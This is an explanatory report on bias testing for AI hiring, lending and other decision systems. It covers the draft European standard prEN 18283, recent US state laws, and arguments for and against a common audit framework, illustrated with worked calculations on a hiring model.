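The draft, prEN 18283, has the prefix "pr" because the standards bodies have not yet approved it. According to DIN's summary, it covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from design choices such as the type of algorithm. It includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The summary also ties the scope to the AI Act, whose duty covers unlawful discrimination even if the provider does not consider it unwanted. Without that link, a provider could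 exclude a harmful bias through the way it writes its specification. For example, the health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs met its specification, which was to predict costs.

According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to:

- identify the groups at risk, starting from the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights;
- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
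- fix its tolerances, meaning the largest errors it will accept, before it runs the tests;
- record all of this in a bias profile, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

Article 21 makes the first step much broader than in a New York City audit. Besides sex, race and ethnic origin, it lists age, disability, religion, sexual orientation, language, social origin, property, genetic features and several others. Few providers have all this information about the people in their test data, so they will have to explain which groups they consider at risk and how they can test for bias against them.

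The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. If recruiters interviewed 39 of the 52 people the hiring model selects from group A but only 10 of the 31 from group B, the ratio would fall from 0.60 to 0.26, and the compulsory tests would not detect the drop. Requiring outcome tests could be impractical because the provider may have no access to its customers' interview records. But leaving them optional means a provider could follow the standard without finding out how its model affects people.

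The draft prEN 18283 also puts the burden of proof on the provider, which has to show that its system is acceptable. Under an ordinary significance test, by contrast, a provider with little data will usually pass.

The hiring model shows how much this matters. It selects 48 of 60 qualified applicants in group A and 24 of 30 in group B, so the measured gap in true positive rates is zero and an ordinary test would find nothing. One way to apply the stricter rule is to calculate how far the true gap could plausibly be from the measured one:

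margin = 1.645 × √[0.8 × 0.2 × (1/60 + 1/30)] = 0.147

The figure 0.8 is the true positive rate, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a 90% confidence interval. The true gap could plausibly be almost 15 percentage points in either direction. If the provider had set a tolerance of 10 points, the model would not pass, because 200 applicants are too few to rule out a larger gap. With the same rates and about 220 applicants from each group, it would pass.

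This protects small minorities better than an ordinary test does, because a lack of data no longer helps the provider pass. However, a provider can make the test easier to pass by choosing a wider tolerance. At 15 points, the model would pass on the original 200 applicants.

### What would still be the provider's choice

Applied to the hiring model, the draft would fix the order of the work and leave most of the judgments to the provider:

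| Step | What the draft fixes | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | The list of categories to start from | Which groups are at risk from this model |
| Metric | A justified metric for each risk | Selection rates, true positive rates or another |
| Tolerance | A limit set before testing | 10 points, 15 points or another figure |
| Test of the data | Compulsory | How to respond to base rates of 60% and 30% |
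| Test of the output | Compulsory | Which applicants' records to test on |
| Test of real outcomes | Recommended | Whether to follow up recruiters' decisions |
| Record | A bias profile | How to justify each decision |

Two providers could follow every step with the same model and reach opposite results. One that trusts the job ratings might compare true positive rates, allow a gap of up to 15 points, and pass. Another that distrusts the ratings might compare selection rates, where the gap is 21 points, allow only 10, and fail. According to Napolitano, the draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every metric at once.

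Fixing the metric and tolerance in advance still rules out running every metric and then choosing a few that look good, as some toolkit users did in the study by Balayn and colleagues. But this order is hard to enforce because developers test a model many times while they build it, so a provider may already know which metric will give a good result when it writes down its choice. An authority would need dated records of the earlier tests to detect this.

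Davis and Schmidt anticipated that such a standard would be hard to write, because a vague one gives providers little guidance and a prescriptive one will not suit the many different uses of AI. They also question whether bodies with mainly technical expertise have the legitimacy to settle disputes over values. In January 2025 the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. The draft's solution is to prescribe a procedure and let each provider justify its own values, so much will depend on how critically the authorities read those justifications.

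Napolitano points out that only the provider and the authorities see a model's bias profile, and that applicants have no right to know in advance which metric or tolerance the provider chose. A rejected applicant would never see a 15-point tolerance, whether they would find it acceptable or outrageous. The drafting process has drawn similar criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

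### Bias-testing duties in US states

US states have moved away from a general duty to look for bias. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which would have required companies using such systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, two months before the law was due to start (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that concentrates on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*).

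| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duty to test for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Applies from 1 January 2027 | None |
| Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms | In force | Insurers must check whether their models discriminate unfairly |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Indirect: a hiring tool must not discriminate unlawfully to qualify for an exception |
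| California's employment rules | In force since October 2025 | Indirect: testing, or its absence, can be evidence in a lawsuit |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | In force since January 2026 | None, although discriminatory use is illegal |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to give the companies that use their systems a description of the intended uses, the kinds of training data and the known limitations. A company that turns someone down for a job, loan or home with the help of such a system has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can ask for the system's name and version, and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law does not require anyone to compare results across groups, so a rejected applicant will learn that a model influenced the decision but not whether it rejects people of her race or age more often.

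The law may still encourage testing because it leaves discrimination claims intact. When someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between the developer and the company that used the system. A contract cannot make one side pay for the other's discrimination, and compliance with the new law is no defence. A developer that might have to pay for its share of the harm has reason to run group comparisons that the new law does not require.

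Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The detailed rules were still an interim draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. State officials had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

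California's privacy rules cover fewer systems than Colorado's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only when a business uses a system's output to make an important decision without human involvement. If a trained recruiter reviews a hiring model's output with other information and has the authority to reject its recommendation, California's rules do not apply, but Colorado's would if the output has more than a trivial influence on the decision.

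Where California's rules apply, a business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. Tools that only assess a person's ability to do a job are exempt, provided they work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully. An employer would be unwise to rely on this exception without a bias test, but the rule does not specify one. Similarly, California's separate employment rules do not require testing, but a court can consider the quality, scope and results of an employer's tests and how the employer responded to them.

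States that want to go further may face federal opposition. In July 2026 the Trump administration put forward a proposal aimed at state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

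## The arguments for and against a common framework

People who call for a common framework for bias testing want different things. A framework could fix as little as the contents of an audit report, as *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes, or as much as the score a model needs to pass. For the hiring model, the main options are:

| What everyone would share | What it would mean for the hiring model | Closest example |
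|---|---|---|
| A single metric with a pass mark | An impact ratio of at least 0.8 | The four-fifths rule, as toolkits apply it |
| A menu of metrics with rules for choosing | Compare true positive rates if the job ratings are trustworthy, and selection rates if not | The decision tree in Aequitas |
| The audit procedure | Record the groups, metric and tolerance before running any test | The draft European standard, prEN 18283 |
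| The reporting format | Test in any way, but publish the same facts as everyone else | Audit cards |

Real rules can mix these. New York City's law fixes a metric and requires publication, but has no pass mark.

### What advocates expect from consistency

One argument for a common framework is that it could let buyers compare products. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that shared benchmarks for each industry would let lenders compare ways of reducing bias without revealing their models. In 2024 Anthropic wanted NIST, the US standards institute, to build a standardised benchmark for all generative AI developers, according to Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how*.

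Existing bias scores are a poor basis for comparing models. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten language models, including GPT-5.2. Eight of the tests detected bias, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and randomly shuffled rankings would agree at least that well 83% of the time. The other two tests, one of which was BBQ, found almost no bias because the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

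The tests also gave conflicting results about the direction of the bias. When the models had to choose between two equal job candidates, they tended to pick the woman, but their descriptions of imaginary people tended to follow gender stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates, so the researchers had to leave it out of the ranking. They think refusing may be the right response and suggest reporting refusals separately.

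These results give buyers a good reason to insist on one test, since they cannot compare scores from different tests. But whoever picked the test would also decide which kind of bias counts. A model that does well at choosing candidates could still be a bad choice for writing job adverts. The test would also need to be longer. Guey and colleagues estimate that the test based on imaginary people would need about 248 questions, instead of 40, to rank such similar models reliably. They rebuilt all ten tests with 12 to 40 questions each, so small samples may explain some of the disagreement. But adding six weaker models, which should have been easier to tell apart, did not bring the rankings closer together.

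Consistency should also help regulators. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the lack of harmonised metrics and procedures among the barriers to auditing. New York's experience partly supports this. Because the city prescribed the formula for impact ratios, researchers could tell that a published ratio above 1 had to be wrong, but having a standard formula did not lead the city to look for violations.

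In much of the world there are few audits to standardise. Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published second- and third-party audits of working systems in Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific over ten years, compared with hundreds of known public-sector algorithms. Magaard thinks the cause is a lack of money and legal duties, and that auditors would acquire the skills if someone paid for the work. Magaard proposes that the development agencies and charities that fund these systems insist on independent evaluation. A common standard would help these funders specify what they want, but the audits would still need funding.

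A known test also lets developers check their models before release. pymetrics did this with the four-fifths rule, but researchers still found adverse impact in individual positions. Developers will test early for what the rule covers and may miss other kinds of bias.

Several companies often supply parts of one hiring process. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that if each company optimises for a different metric, the whole process may satisfy none of them. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. One vendor's screening tool selects 50 applicants from each group, so its selection rates are equal. Those selected include 48 qualified people from group A and 27 from group B. Another vendor's interview tool then passes two-thirds of the qualified people from each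 group and nobody else, so its true positive rates are equal. That leaves 32 people from group A and 18 from group B. Over the whole process, the selection rates are 32% and 18%, and the true positive rates are 53% and 60%, so the process fails both tests even though each tool passes its own. If both tools had equalised the same rate, the whole process would have equalised it too.

### Whether a standard would stop flattering audits

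US Senator John Hickenlooper told Axios that without baseline standards, companies would hire the cheapest auditor to tick the boxes. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that audits without clear standards give false assurance, and that a company can take credit for such an audit without doing the work.

Requiring a single metric would stop auditors from choosing the most flattering one, but they could still get a good result in other ways. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using Fairlearn to narrow the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 percentage points, about twice that of the other types. On one division, though, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest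 of the four. A lender could publish only that result and truthfully say that it had used the required metric.

Black and colleagues want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. These rules govern procedure, so a standard that covers only the metric would not be enough.

### Objections to a fixed metric and pass mark

The most common objection is that the right metric depends on the decision. Davis and Schmidt stress that fairness depends heavily on context, and Napolitano adds that the choice of metric reflects the kind of society people want. Setting different rules for each industry would partly answer this objection but would not settle disputes about a single kind of decision, such as the dispute over COMPAS.

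A pass mark can fail even when everyone accepts the metric. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, studied decisions in which location matters, such as lending and insurance. Their measure compares people with similar merit who live in different places. It rises when the person from the area with more members of a protected group gets the worse result. Some of this happens by chance even if the system is fair, and how much depends on the city's geography. They give an example with two simulated cities:

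| | City A | City B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truth in the simulation | Fair | Unfair |
| Measured disparity | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Limit borrowed from other cities | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Result with the borrowed limit | Flagged | Not flagged |
| City's own limit | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Result with the city's own limit | Not flagged | Flagged |

The borrowed limit is wrong for both cities. A city's local limit is the score that a fair system there would exceed about 5% of the time. Across the simulations, borrowed limits flagged up to 21% of fair systems, while local limits flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%. But the audit with local limits caught only 22% of unfair systems, so passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

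Jafta and colleagues would standardise the procedure instead:

1. The regulator, with experts and the people affected, decides who counts as comparable.
2. The regulator decides how much regional variation a fair system may show.
3. The auditor models where protected groups live and how location affects people's records, without looking at the system's decisions.
4. The auditor calculates the disparity and its uncertainty.
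5. The auditor works out what a fair system would score in this population and compares the two.
6. The auditor reports the result, the regulator's choices and the limits of the conclusion.

The regulator must make its choices before anyone examines the outcomes, or it could adjust those choices to get the result it wants. The choices also depend on what the model is used for. Charging more for flood insurance in a rainy area is legitimate, but lowering someone's credit score because their neighbours are poor is not. The case against a pass mark is weaker where geography matters less, as in hiring for a single office.

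Another objection is that developers will game any fixed metric. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of models tuned to pass a demographic parity test while still discriminating through proxies. It proposes requiring evidence for every claim and setting several separate requirements, so that a good fairness score cannot make up for poor auditability. These measures make gaming harder, though a developer can still aim for the minimum on each requirement.

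Keeping the metric secret would also make gaming harder, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that people cannot properly analyse a system without knowing its metrics. A regulator could publish the metric and keep the test data private.

### Objections to standards in general

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and soon go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images. This concern fits language models well, since leading models now get almost perfect scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions. It applies less to selection rates, whose meaning hasn't changed since 1978.

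They propose a permanent board that keeps updating the standards. They point to financial accounting, where independent bodies set the rules and outside auditors get extensive access to a company while keeping its secrets. They also cite the US drug regulator, which inspects manufacturers regularly and publishes the results. They warn, however, that inconsistent national rules have raised the cost of medicines and that companies can gain too much influence over their regulators. In the 2025 version of the paper, Manheim and colleagues add that industry-led standards lack credibility.

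Accounting may be a better guide to organising AI auditors than to certifying that a model is fair. Nicola Morini Bianzino, then chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, told Axios that AI audits might look more like a bank's risk management than a certifying mark, because it was unclear how anyone could technically certify a model.

Even a well-run board would have to make value judgements. Davis and Schmidt doubt that private standards bodies have the legitimacy to make them alone, and add that these bodies may never reach a consensus among groups with opposing interests. Jafta and colleagues partly address the problem by leaving the value judgements to the regulator and the calculations to the auditor. Letting each company choose its own metric also avoids the problem, but companies have even less legitimacy and an interest in the result.

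Cost is harder to assess because neither side gives figures. According to the gu-log blog post *No Standards for AI Auditing?* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng worries that expensive audits would suit only companies like Google and OpenAI. He was discussing AI audits in general. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) call for compulsory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. They argue that audits could speed up the technology's development as the public comes to value auditing. That may be true in the long run, but it does not help a small company pay for its first audit.

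Small companies also have less data, which would make it harder for them to meet the burden of proof in the draft European standard. A new competitor might need years to collect enough records, which a large vendor could do in days.

Audits can also comply with a detailed standard without achieving its purpose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examines a US standard for checking software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. The standard's developers wanted each laboratory to find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. All five audit reports reviewed in the paper could count as compliant, but none set limits based on observed failures. Words such as "address" and "consider" let laboratories comply with little or no testing. A US court has treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results as evidence.

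Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what and how much testing is required at minimum. They also recommend that people other than the standards' future users help write them. This advice applies to prEN 18283, which requires providers to justify their choice of metric. Unless the final text explains what a good justification contains, providers might be able to comply by writing only a sentence or two.

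### Which objections apply to which option

| Objection | Metric and pass mark | Menu of metrics | Procedure | Reporting format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right metric depends on the decision | Serious | Moderate | Slight | None |
| Developers will game it | Serious | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| It will preserve weak methods | Serious | Moderate | Slight | Slight |
| Private bodies will settle questions of value | Serious | Serious | Moderate | Slight |
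| Costs favour large firms | Slight | Slight | Serious | Moderate |
| Companies can comply without testing well | Moderate | Moderate | Serious | Serious |

Most of the objections are to the pass mark, but it is easy to apply and hard to misunderstand. A reporting format leaves the choice of test open, so it avoids nearly all the disputes over values but cannot prevent a bad test. At least one of New York's published audits, for example, used random numbers as test scores.

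A good format would still let readers notice such a test. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) explains that audits only produce information, which other people must use to hold someone accountable. Strong audits therefore document their questions, their thresholds and the flaws in the data. Napolitano points out that a dispute over the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA reached the EU's highest court only because someone refused credit challenged the decision. People who do not know how a system judged them are unlikely to challenge a decision.

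### A public dashboard for fairness

Teodorescu and colleagues propose a framework that combines a menu of metrics with a reporting format. Companies whose predictive services use protected attributes would audit themselves every year and publish the results on a central public platform. Each service would have a dashboard showing:

- its results on several metrics, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, with an explanation of each;
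- filters for protected attributes, and the number of people in the selected group;
- the date and the names of the datasets, with an encrypted copy of the data for later checks;
- a flag showing whether the standards body's own auditors have examined the company's reports;
- a disclaimer that no AI is completely unbiased.

People would see a link to the results just before using the service. Officials could check services at random, and companies that complied could display a badge like the CE mark on European products. Binding law would cover only high-risk systems.

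The dashboard would show that the hiring model meets equal opportunity but fails demographic parity, instead of letting the vendor advertise only the first result. The stored data would make it harder to change the figures later. The badge is a weaker idea because the proposal sets no pass mark and relies on companies to test themselves. A badge would mainly show that a company had filed its results, but many customers would take it to mean that the product was fair. Random checks would help, but Teodorescu and colleagues admit that the scheme would be hard to enforce.

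They also worry about the computing required, and calculate that seven protected attributes would need 5,040 scores for each metric. But that is the number of orders in which seven filters can be applied, and the order makes no difference. If each attribute had two values, there would be 2,186 possible groups. More values could produce far more groups, and many would be too small to test. For large datasets, they suggest LiFT, the toolkit that LinkedIn has neglected.

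### Auditing the system's purpose

A dashboard of this kind would probably not have exposed the flaw in the health algorithm, which predicted costs instead of medical need. The "power test" that Ragnedda and Ruiu propose starts earlier, with the choice of objective. Each of its questions requires specific evidence:

| Question | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, what would happen without automation, and why any stand-in measure represents the real goal |
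| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data and model, and whether a public body can inspect the system, have it tested independently and change supplier |
| Who benefits and who bears the errors? | Whether savings for the organisation create delays, paperwork or appeals for other people |
| Who can contest a decision? | Whether people can correct their data, reach a human with authority and get a timely remedy |

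Ragnedda and Ruiu also want the communities affected to have a say in a system's objective before anyone uses it. The EU only encourages this "where appropriate" in its impact assessments for high-risk systems. Ragnedda and Ruiu do not think the test needs a new regulator or a new kind of auditor. Governments could add its questions to existing assessments, purchasing reviews and public records, such as the records of algorithms' purpose and ownership that public bodies publish under a UK standard.

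The power test is hard to standardise because people disagree about which objectives are legitimate, but much of the evidence is factual. An auditor can record who chose medical costs as the target, whether anyone considered using a measure of illness instead, and how many patients have successfully challenged a score. A common reporting format could require these facts even if auditors disagree about what the system should be for.
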